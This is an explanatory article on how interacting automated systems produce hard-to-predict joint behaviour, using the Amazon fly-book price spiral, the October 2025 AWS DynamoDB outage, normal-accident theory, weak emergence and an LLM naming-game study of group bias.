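# Emergent Opacity of Interacting Automated Systems

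## Background: two simple pricing rules and a $23 million book

Emergent opacity is the difficulty of predicting or explaining what several automated systems do together, when that difficulty comes from their interactions rather than from any single system. Shop prices, share trades, news feeds and computer networks all depend on programs that respond to other programs. People might understand each program completely and still be unable to predict what the programs will do together, or to explain it afterwards. How often this happens is disputed. A case from online bookselling is a good starting point because the arithmetic is easy to check.

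In spring 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 classic of developmental biology, which was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91. Eisen wrote in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first thought this was a joke. But the two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings, and the next day both prices were nearly $2.8 million. By that evening, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57.

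Eisen kept reloading the page and found a pattern. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both sellers were evidently using software that set prices by formula, and Eisen guessed at their motives. Presumably profnath had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Perhaps bordeebook had no copy and was counting on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It could then buy profnath's copy to fill the order, and the 27% markup would compensate it for the extra work.

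### The arithmetic

Neither formula contains any growth. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's program would set $99.83 and leave it there, and bordeebook's would set $127.06 and leave it there. Growth appears only when each price becomes the input to the other formula. One full round then multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of almost 27%. After *n* rounds a starting price has grown by a factor of 1.2684 to the power *n*.

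| Rounds completed | bordeebook's price, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,623 |
| 30 | $125,309 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $14.6 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, that takes less than two months. The same multiplication fits the prices Eisen recorded. Two rounds after the first day's listing, it gives $3,536,674, within two dollars of the listed price. After eight more rounds, it comes within $50 of the April 18th peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day, after somebody had apparently noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Soon bordeebook's price dropped to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much, so its formula was still running. If profnath's formula had resumed unchanged, the prices would have passed the old peak again in 51 rounds.

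Prices rise if the product of the two factors is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If profnath's factor had stayed at 0.9983 but bordeebook had also undercut, with a factor of 0.98, the product would have been 0.9783, and $100 would have shrunk to $32 over the same 52 rounds. Prices would have held steady if bordeebook's factor had been 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. A markup of 0.1% over profnath's price would therefore have sent both prices slowly down, and a markup of 0.3% would have sent them slowly up. This threshold can't be determined from bordeebook's program alone, because it depends on profnath's factor.

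Booksellers are more familiar with automated pricing that drives prices down. An article on the fly book from ILAB, the International League of Antiquarian Booksellers, describes most book prices under these programs as racing to the bottom, with an occasional leap to an absurd height. Rules that subtract a fixed amount can also have this effect. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report on third-party software that could hold a seller's price at, for example, $1 below its rivals'. Two sellers with that rule would take a $100 book to zero in fifty rounds unless one of them had set a floor. Eisen complained that the programs pricing the fly book had no built-in sanity check. A ceiling of $1,000 in either program would have stopped the climb.

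The episode surprised the sellers, but it was not opaque. Each seller knew one formula, and presumably neither had thought about how the two would interact. Anyone who knew both factors could have multiplied them and predicted the result. Eisen worked out the factors from public prices within days, without seeing either program, and could then predict the next price to five significant digits. He suspected that three or more sellers could produce stranger patterns that would be harder to analyze, but a case with two multipliers cannot test that.

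### The basic terms

Each of the two pricing programs is a *component*, meaning an algorithm, model or agent that is part of a larger system and has its own rule for turning inputs into actions. The *joint behavior* of a set of components is what they do together over time. In this case, it is a price path that peaked at $23.7 million.

The *interaction rule* specifies which component's output reaches which other component, in what order, and with what delay. It is easy to overlook because it appears in neither seller's multiplier. If each program had updated every fifteen minutes instead of once a day, with the same multipliers, the 52 rounds would have taken thirteen hours. If profnath's program had instead compared its price with the cheapest rival copy of any kind, including used ones, the same multipliers would have produced no spiral. Profnath's program would have set $35.48, bordeebook's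 would have set $45.08, and both prices would have stayed there for as long as the cheapest used copy cost $35.54.

In a *feedback loop*, a component's output changes its own later input. The price that profnath's program set on Monday raised bordeebook's price, which was the input to profnath's program on Tuesday. Feedback can also keep a value steady. A thermostat switches the heating off when the room gets warm and on again when it cools, which keeps the temperature roughly constant. Engineers build feedback into machines mostly for this steadying effect. Whether a loop steadies or amplifies often depends on the whole circuit, as with the product of the two pricing factors, so inspecting one component may not reveal it.

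Both booksellers used *fixed rules*, which stay the same until a person edits them. A *learning algorithm* changes its own rule in response to data. A simple one for pricing might try a range of prices, track the profit from each, and choose the more profitable ones more often while occasionally trying the rest. Its code can be short and clear, but a reader cannot predict the price from the code alone, because the price it sets in June depends on what happened in May, including what its rivals charged.

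Most current AI comes from a more elaborate kind of learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this method, deep learning, as a way for a program to learn an ability from examples instead of hand-written instructions. The program passes data through layers of connected nodes, and whenever it makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. Training may end before a firm puts the program to use, so that the program stays fixed, or it may continue during use, in which case the other components may be changing the program as they interact with it.

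A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning model trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An *LLM agent* is an LLM set up to take actions, such as sending messages, buying things or setting prices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build agents by connecting the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, with additional software to tie these together. A user then states a goal in ordinary language. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, choose its own tools, and change things on a computer rather than only converse. Nearly all 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Agents with different owners may therefore run on similar models, and they may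 fail in the same way at the same time.

An LLM agent's rule for turning inputs into actions is its combination of model, instructions, memory and tools. Nobody can write that rule down as a multiplier, and general-purpose AI systems sometimes give different outputs for identical inputs. When LLM agents interact, an observer's confusion may come partly from the interaction and partly from not fully understanding any single agent. The fly book is a useful example because both pricing rules are simple, so the difficulty comes only from their interaction.

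The last term, *equilibrium*, comes from economics and game theory and means a state in which no party gains by changing alone. Suppose two sellers can each get copies of a book for $40, and buyers always choose the cheaper offer. If both charge $40, they are in equilibrium, because a seller who raises the price loses every sale and a seller who cuts it loses money on every copy. The fly book's $23 million price was far from an equilibrium. Almost certainly neither seller could find a buyer, and either could have done better by dropping alone to $100. Prices can also stop changing without being in equilibrium. In the variant where profnath's program took account of used copies, the prices settle at $35.48 and $45.08 because the formulas produce no further changes, but one of the sellers might still earn more at some other price. An equilibrium is a state where parties could settle if each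 pursued its own interest. A particular set of programs may not reach it, and the two booksellers' formulas did not take profits into account at all.

### Where such systems run

Retail pricing has changed considerably since 2011. Lombardelli and Patel (2026), in *This time it's personal*, report a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 firms. The survey separated rules-based pricing (preset rules such as peak and off-peak fares) from market-responsive pricing, in which algorithms adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors. About 21% of firms used market-responsive pricing at the start of 2026, and 31% expected to within a year. These figures can include simple rules as well as learning algorithms, since a fixed multiplier on a rival's price, like profnath's, would also meet the Bank's definition. They are not evidence that runaway prices are widespread. The share of UK hotel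 rates that change at least once a month rose from around 15% in 2005 to roughly 80%, yet hotel prices rose about as much as the prices of other services over those years. Lombardelli and Patel do mention experiments in which algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price.

Fuel prices change more often. German petrol stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day in early 2024, according to the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the national competition authority. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20 changes a day by 2026, in seven or eight daily cycles of sharp rises and gradual declines. These counts do not separate changes made by software from those made by people. Since 1 April 2026, a German law has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. In the terms above, the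 law changes the interaction rule but not each station's formula.

*AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (Rico, 2026) describes a proposed class action on behalf of California drivers over Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system used worldwide. The plaintiffs allege that Kalibrate helps stations coordinate high prices and discourages them from undercutting their neighbors, on the ground that this would set off a "downward spiral". No court has tested the allegation yet. The spiral is the same as the booksellers' race to the bottom, which happens when the product of the factors is below 1.

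Programs on stock exchanges respond to one another in the same way but much faster, and their best-known failure is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On social media and video sites, the loop includes people. Ranking algorithms select what people see, and their clicks become data for the next ranking. Cloud computing, the rental of computing power from large data centers, depends on programs that manage other programs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces a major outage in October 2025 to an unlucky interaction between two copies of one such program.

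The newest case is LLM agents dealing with each other. By July 2026, agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, according to the payments trade publication PYMNTS (*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026). When a supplier's agent answers a buyer's agent, the two form what *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) calls a multi-agent system. Solomon's article introduces research by the Gradient Institute for the Australian AI Safety Institute. That research starts from the premise that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. The fly book supports this premise, if a pricing formula counts as reliable when it does exactly what its owner set it to do.

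PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that competing AI companies were drafting shared protocols in November 2026 for how these agents communicate. A shared protocol can settle how one firm's agent reaches another's, but it doesn't determine what either agent will do with the message. Each firm knows at most how its own agent will respond, just as profnath and bordeebook each knew at most their own pricing rule.

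## What it means for joint behavior to be opaque

Opacity that comes from interaction would remain even if every system's rules were published, so its definition has to assume that the rules are public. This separates it from secrecy, as when a bookseller cannot see a rival's private pricing formula, which publication would solve. Joint behavior is *opaque in advance* if people who know the components could not foresee it, and *opaque afterwards* if investigators cannot explain it even with records of what happened.

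Philosophers of computer simulation have argued over a similar definition, which Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. He calls a process opaque relative to a person at a time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and *essentially* opaque if human nature rules out knowing them. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that nobody has settled which elements are relevant. If every addition inside the computer counts, all large simulations are opaque, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to know them all. If only the main stages count, a scientist may know all the relevant elements. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

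The opacity of joint behavior comes in degrees, and it depends on who is looking and when. The price of the fly book puzzled Eisen on the first day, but a few days later he could explain it with simple arithmetic.

The opacity of a single component is a separate problem from the opacity of joint behavior. In *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the technical illiteracy of the public, and a form that arises from the character and scale of machine learning itself. A single credit-scoring network can have all three without interacting with any other program. To test whether interaction adds any opacity, suppose that the owners publish their code, the investigators are experts, and a short readable rule replaces each neural network. Any opacity that remains comes from the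 interaction.

Real systems rarely separate the two so cleanly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across company boundaries, lists "cross-organisational opacity" and "emergent multi-agent behaviour" as separate entries. The first arises because each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems. The second is behavior that arises between agents and that none shows alone. Two companies' agents could easily produce both at once.

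### Four abilities

"Understanding" a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain what it did, attribute the outcome to particular components, or control it. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

A German driver who has noticed that petrol prices rise at noon can predict the increase without knowing about the law behind it. An engineer may be able to reconstruct why two programs collided but have no idea when they will collide again. Even a full explanation can leave it unclear who is responsible. In the fly book case, the two sellers' multipliers account for the whole price spiral, but either multiplier would have been harmless if paired with a different one, and the arithmetic does not determine which seller should have set a ceiling. In larger systems, the cause itself may be disputed. Control can require the least knowledge, since a price ceiling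 works whether or not anyone knows why the price is rising.

Anyone who claims that a system is "too complex to understand" therefore needs to specify which ability is missing. A regulator who wants to stop crashes may only need to control the system, while a court awarding damages needs to attribute the harm to its causes.

### The argument

The case for emergent opacity has four premises:

1. People know each component's rule.
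2. The joint behavior depends on interactions that descriptions of the components leave out.
3. There is no practical way to get from the rules and the interactions to the behavior except to run the system.
4. No theory of the whole system supplies the understanding instead.

If all four are true, the joint behavior is opaque.

The premise that people know each component's rules is needed to attribute the opacity to the interaction between components. Without it, the behavior might be just as baffling, but the explanation might be one badly documented program. The premise is false whenever a component follows a rule that its owners did not know about. It is doubtful from the start for LLM agents, because nobody can write down their rules.

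The premise about interactions fails if the behavior of the whole is just the sum of the behavior of the parts. For example, the total electricity used by a hundred servers that never communicate is the sum of their individual meter readings. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that AI agents are different. It concludes that collective behavior cannot be reliably inferred from individual agents, citing populations of agents that develop shared conventions and strong collective biases.

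A shortcut would refute the third premise. The fly book has one, since anyone with both multipliers can calculate later prices without running either program. A proof would do as well, or an efficient search through the possibilities. The word "practical" matters here, since a calculation that takes longer than the events it predicts is no use as a forecast. The exception for running the system matters too. Someone who can run a faithful copy beforehand can foresee the behavior that way, so the premise leads to opacity only where such a copy is unavailable or too slow. (Interactions that can be worked through only step by step are what philosophers call weak emergence.)

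A successful theory of the whole would refute the last premise, and *Physics of Agents* (2026) offers a candidate. Its model treats AI agents as holding one of two opinions on a question. The probability that an agent adopts either one depends on its persona, the question, and the opinions of the agents connected to it. The model accurately predicted collective behavior on questions and kinds of network that were not used to fit it. It still follows each agent, but with a simple probability in place of a language model, so it might equally count as a shortcut. Either way, the argument fails for this kind of behavior. Negotiating contracts is much more complex than choosing between two opinions, though, and a model of it would need many more variables.

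Even if all four premises hold, they support the claim that joint behavior is opaque in advance much better than the claim that it is opaque afterwards. Forecasters have to consider everything that might happen, while investigators have a record of what did. The behavior is opaque afterwards only if that record is also missing, scattered among several owners, or too long for anyone to follow. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that groups of LLM agents are unusually easy to study because they communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read the messages and question the agents about them. This is an advantage over a log of share orders, but an agent's explanation of its actions is another output of the model and may be wrong.

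### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is a good test of these definitions because one company owned every component and published an account of what happened. The outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19 in the company's Northern Virginia region and lasted until 2:20 PM the next day.

The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so software keeps them up to date. A program called the Planner monitors the machines that receive traffic and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and the share of traffic for each. Three programs called Enactors put the plans into effect.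 They run independently in separate groups of data centers so that the work continues if one fails.

AWS described the following sequence:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan in force, and started updating DynamoDB's various addresses. It was unusually slow.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it quickly everywhere, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
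4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and installed its old plan there, over the newer one. Its check should have prevented this, but the check was long out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. That removed every numerical address from the record.

DynamoDB was still running, but programs that looked up its address got an empty result. The Enactors could not repair the record because the deletion had left the system in a state that blocked further updates.

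Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source by 12:38 AM, fifty minutes after the failure began, and restored them by 2:25 AM. The account published three days after the outage had gaps. Gergely Orosz complained in *What caused the large AWS outage?* (2025) that it did not explain why one Enactor had been slow. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained this in a December talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns using a lock, and one that fails to get it waits before trying again. Normally the failures are spread evenly among the three, but this time one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. Howard also said that the system couldn't recover by itself because each update saves a pointer to the previous plan, so that operators can go back to it, and the code couldn't handle a previous plan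 that no longer existed.

So the outage was not opaque afterwards. What remains unexplained is the losing streak itself, which may have been no more than bad luck.

AWS engineers gained control of the system before they could explain the failure. By 5:38 AM they had switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, knowing that there was a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which programs happen to act) but not exactly which one. By October 22 they had a checked fix. To find the exact sequence of events, they had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems. An AI tool helped, although the first anomaly it flagged, at 11:49:33 PM, was an effect of the failure, not its cause.

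Nobody at AWS foresaw the outage, and ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the race condition behind it. Howard said that a test could run a million times without the steps occurring in the order that causes the failure. Yet two outsiders reproduced the race within weeks. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, wrote a simplified version with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker is a program that searches every possible order of steps for one that breaks a stated condition. Here the condition was that the DNS record must never be deleted once a newer plan has been applied, and the checker found a violation after storing 23,201 states. In that sequence, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, the slower one installs plan 3, and the clean-up then deletes plan 3.

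This is the kind of shortcut that the third premise rules out, and it worked better than running the real software. Younas admits to having the benefit of hindsight, but Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, claims that anyone familiar with such systems can foresee the race. That claim is too strong, because AWS has plenty of people familiar with such systems and the fault still reached production.

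Demirbas's model is better evidence for the second premise. In its first version, each Enactor did all its work in one uninterrupted step, and the race could not occur. The race appeared when Demirbas split the work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it, and cleaning up. Each Enactor's job was the same in both versions, but in the second, another Enactor could act between the steps. No description of one Enactor working alone would include this possibility.

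The first premise is weaker than one might expect. After the outage, AWS built its own formal model and found that the original design was correct. Later code changes had introduced the race condition. The engineers knew the rule each Enactor was supposed to follow, but the running program followed a slightly different one. Howard concluded that a formal model made at the start would not necessarily have helped.

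The outage is best described as opaque in advance to the people who ran the system, given the tests and documents they had. It was far from essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because a model checker and an accurate description of the current code would probably have been enough to predict it.

### The collapse that followed

The outage continued after the DNS records were restored. AWS rents out virtual computers through a service called EC2. A program manages the physical servers they run on, and it must keep renewing a lease on each server, which depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual computers on servers without a lease.

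When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew all its leases. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS called this state "congestive collapse" and wrote that it had no established recovery procedure for it. After trying several remedies, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 AM, which emptied the queues. The manager had all its leases again by 5:28 AM.

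Every part of the manager was doing something sensible, since retrying is how programs cope with brief failures. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the general pattern as a cycle in which components that would each settle down alone keep destabilizing one another. Its main example is a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one, clients resend unanswered requests, the server uses its capacity on duplicates, and the delay causes more resending. The backlog then grows without limit even though new requests have returned to 30 per step. Having the server handle original requests before repeated ones can eliminate the problem without adding capacity. This strongly supports the premise that the behavior depends on the interactions.

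The claim that no theory covers such behavior is much harder to defend, because *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the outage, analyzes these collapses mathematically. Four of its six authors worked at least partly for AWS. In its simplest example, a server handles 10 requests per second and receives 9.5, and clients resend unanswered requests after nine seconds. A request that joins a queue of 90 waits nine seconds, so beyond roughly that length clients resend before the server reaches their requests. The server can spare only half a request per second, so it falls behind once clients resend a little more than one request in twenty. In a simulation, a 200-second surge left the queue full for at least another 600 seconds. Cutting arrivals to 8 per second quadruples the spare capacity, and the queue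 then cleared quickly.

The theory tracks two totals rather than individual requests: the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be resent. From these it can show in milliseconds which settings are dangerous. Alvaro and colleagues found that models with three or fewer servers reproduced many of the failures seen in a very large cloud system. They needed short simulation runs to adjust the model before its numbers were accurate, so the theory doesn't entirely replace simulation. A general theory of retries is also little help during an outage unless somebody has already applied it to the program that is failing. AWS has since announced tests of the lease manager's recovery.

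### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that harmless parts can combine into a disaster nobody foresaw in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four things failed at the plant, any one of which operators could easily have handled alone. The combined failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

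Perrow named two properties that make such accidents possible. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has *tight coupling* if a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little room to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident of this kind however hard people try to prevent it. The accident is "normal" in that sense, though it may still be rare. The encyclopedia entry excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger* explosion because it attributes all three to large, avoidable mistakes.

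The AWS outage fits the description well. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to it, including the spare Enactors, the lock and the clean-up. All five were there to make the system more reliable. Perrow also wrote about opacity while a failure is happening, after the chance to foresee it and before anyone can explain it. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he describes the interactions as "not only unexpected, but are incomprehensible for some critical period of time". At AWS that period was fairly short. Hundreds of alarms went off, and the team took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause.

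Perrow concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign the most dangerous systems of this type. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow based his conclusion on the idea that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail. They accept this for redundancy (spare parts and backup devices), but point out that engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to prevent many of them, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

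The objection is a good one, and it depends on distinguishing prediction from control. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give a recent example from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers had begun to swing up and down. The fault was hard to find without investigating afterward. They designed a replacement for the program that managed the servers and proved that it would settle again after any shock of a specified kind. They did not need to know about the fault beforehand to prove this. The proof covers only the shocks they specified, so someone still has to decide which shocks to include.

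## Emergence and the limits of explaining a whole by its parts

People often call an outage or a price spiral "emergent" when no single program caused it. Some mean that the parts do not fully determine what the whole does. Others mean only that working out the result from the parts takes a lot of work. If the first group were right, no amount of study of the parts could explain the whole.

### Strong and weak emergence

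The physicist Philip Anderson, in *More Is Different* (1972), accepted reductionism, the view that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including minds and bodies, but denied that anyone could therefore work out everything else from those laws. His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid of three hydrogen atoms with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen passes through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The same laws govern all three molecules, but a chemist who expected sugar to behave like ammonia would be wrong. Anderson's harder example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the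 laws they needed.

Anderson's claim is about what people can work out, and he did not suggest that large objects disobey the laws. Some philosophers go further and defend *strong emergence*. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) uses the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's definition, under which a strongly emergent property cannot change unless the parts change, but no part has it, and it affects the parts through a causal power that does not come from theirs. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic". He also points out that its defenders kept citing the same few papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them then about 25 years old.

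His alternative, *weak emergence*, requires no new causal powers. It applies to a system of parts with a rule for how their states change and a set of "external conditions", meaning the starting state plus anything that enters from outside, including random events. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and these conditions "but only by simulation", that is, by applying the rule one step at a time.

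Bedau's main example of weak emergence is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives. All other cells die or stay dead. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows and scatters debris for hundreds of steps. The only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The price of the fly book is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives the price at any round without working through the rounds before it.

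For software, only weak emergence is at issue, because a program's next action follows from its code, its stored data, its inputs and any random numbers it draws. A crash would be strongly emergent only if some program did something that these did not account for. Engineers who saw that would suspect a hardware fault or an input missing from the logs, and they would almost certainly be right. Many systems also include people, such as shoppers, whose minds might be strongly emergent, but their choices reach the programs as inputs and so count as external conditions.

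### Does "emergent" just mean "not yet understood"?

Bedau's definition depends on what nobody can derive, so it sounds like a label for ignorance. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two such complaints. Epstein (1999) called the idea an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole, and Wilson (2013) objected that it describes our knowledge rather than the world. Superconductivity shows why this worry is reasonable. A physicist who called it underivable at any time during those 30 years would only have been describing the state of physics.

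Bedau replies that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. An imaginary being with unlimited calculating speed would work through the R pentomino's history much faster than we do, but it would still have to calculate all 1,103 steps. He admits that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but he thinks the claim has plenty of empirical support.

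This reply saves the definition, but it doesn't justify every use of the word. To call a particular price path weakly emergent is to bet that no shortcut exists, and somebody may find one next year. (Proving that there is none requires the separate idea of computational irreducibility.)

Weak emergence also isn't the same as opacity. An ordinary computer can run 1,103 steps of Life in a moment, so anyone can find out what the R pentomino will do. Weakly emergent behavior may still be hard to explain because, as Bedau says, a simulation can contain too much accidental detail for anyone to see how the result came about.

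### A word game for language models

LLM agents are a harder test than a grid of cells because their rules are difficult to write down. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using a very small task, the *naming game*. All the agents in a group are copies of one LLM. At each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each then learns what its partner chose.

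For each of its last five encounters, an agent remembers both words, whether they matched, and its score. It is prompted to maximize its own points, with no mention of a wider group. Groups nearly always reach agreement across all their members, even though nothing rewards it.

The researchers used four models (Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family) and eleven pairs of words, most of which carry some social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". An agent's individual bias is its preference before its first encounter, when its memory is empty. The group's bias is the share of runs that end in agreement on a particular word.

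With 24 agents, the group's bias differed from the individual bias in three ways, and both Llama and GPT groups provided examples of each:

- **Amplification.** Agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
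- **Reversal.** Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" tended to settle on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

The outcome also depended on group size. Llama groups reversed from "straight" to "gay" only with six or more agents, so a test with five would have missed the reversal. For GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. Across models and word pairs, the group size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents (Llama choosing between "short" and "tall") to about ten thousand (Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White").

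### From one agent's responses to the group

Each encounter leaves one of four possible records in an agent's memory, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. A memory of up to five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. Flint and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the LLM assigned to the two words in each state. This table is the agent's rule for the task. Simulations that used the table agreed closely with experiments that ran the LLM itself, and they required little enough computation to cover very large groups.

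A much smaller table shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose agents remember only their latest encounter, and each starts with a 60% chance of choosing word A. After a match, an agent repeats the word that matched. After a mismatch, it chooses word B 80% of the time.

In a very large group where everyone plays once per round, let *p* be the share of agents choosing A. A share *p*² of the agents match on A, and all of them choose it again. A share 2*p*(1 − *p*) mismatch, and a fifth of them choose A next. The new share is therefore *p*² + 0.4*p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 60%, the share falls to 46%, 31%, 18%, 9% and 4%, and the whole group ends up on B.

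With only two agents and the same table, A wins 39% of the time. The agents match on A at once in 36% of cases and on B in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they start with a mismatch, after which B is 16 times as likely to win. A pair that matches on A early by chance can stay there forever, but in a large group, agents who have matched on A keep meeting others who choose B, and every mismatch pushes both agents toward B.

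Flint and colleagues describe the full version of this calculation with a rate equation:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Each part has a simple meaning:

- ***x*ₖ** is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, one of the 1,365. The left side, d*x*ₖ/d*t*, is how fast that share is changing.
- **−*x*ₖ** represents agents leaving state *k*. Every encounter adds a new record to an agent's memory, so agents leave a state in proportion to how many are in it.
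- ***x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ** is the probability that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*. Multiplying the two shares is correct only if any agent is equally likely to meet any other.
- ***P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)** is the probability that this meeting puts the agent from state *i* into state *k*. It comes from the table. If the two agents choose A with probabilities *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, the new record shows A from both with probability *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, A from the agent and B from its partner with probability *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ⱼ), and so on.
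- **Σᵢ Σⱼ** adds up these arrivals over every possible pair of states.

Some agents return to the state they left. For example, an agent that remembers five matches on A and then has a sixth still remembers five matches on A, so the gain and loss it adds to that state cancel. The supplement to the paper's 2025 preprint derives the equation by counting gains and losses for both agents in each encounter. This doubles every term on the right-hand side of the equation, and changing the unit of time removes the factor of two.

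In this mean-field theory, each agent responds to the average of all the others, and the theory doesn't represent individuals. Agreement on one word is a steady state of the equation if agents who remember only that word always choose it again. That agreement is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. In the example with the smaller table, only agreement on B is stable. If 1% of agents switch from B to A, only 0.4% choose A in the following round, but if 1% switch from A to B, 1.6% choose B in the following round and the share keeps growing.

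For most combinations of model and word pair, Flint and colleagues found that agreement was stable either on the favored word alone or on either word. When agreement on either word is stable, the starting point determines which word wins. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable. The equation therefore implies that a large group will never agree, and in simulations large groups did not. The equation explains this failure, which nobody could have predicted from an agent's first choice.

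The theory assumes an infinitely large group, so it cannot produce the 0.720 figure for ten GPT agents, a group small enough for chance to matter. The researchers got that figure by running simulations. In this experiment, larger groups were easier to predict than smaller ones because random differences averaged out.

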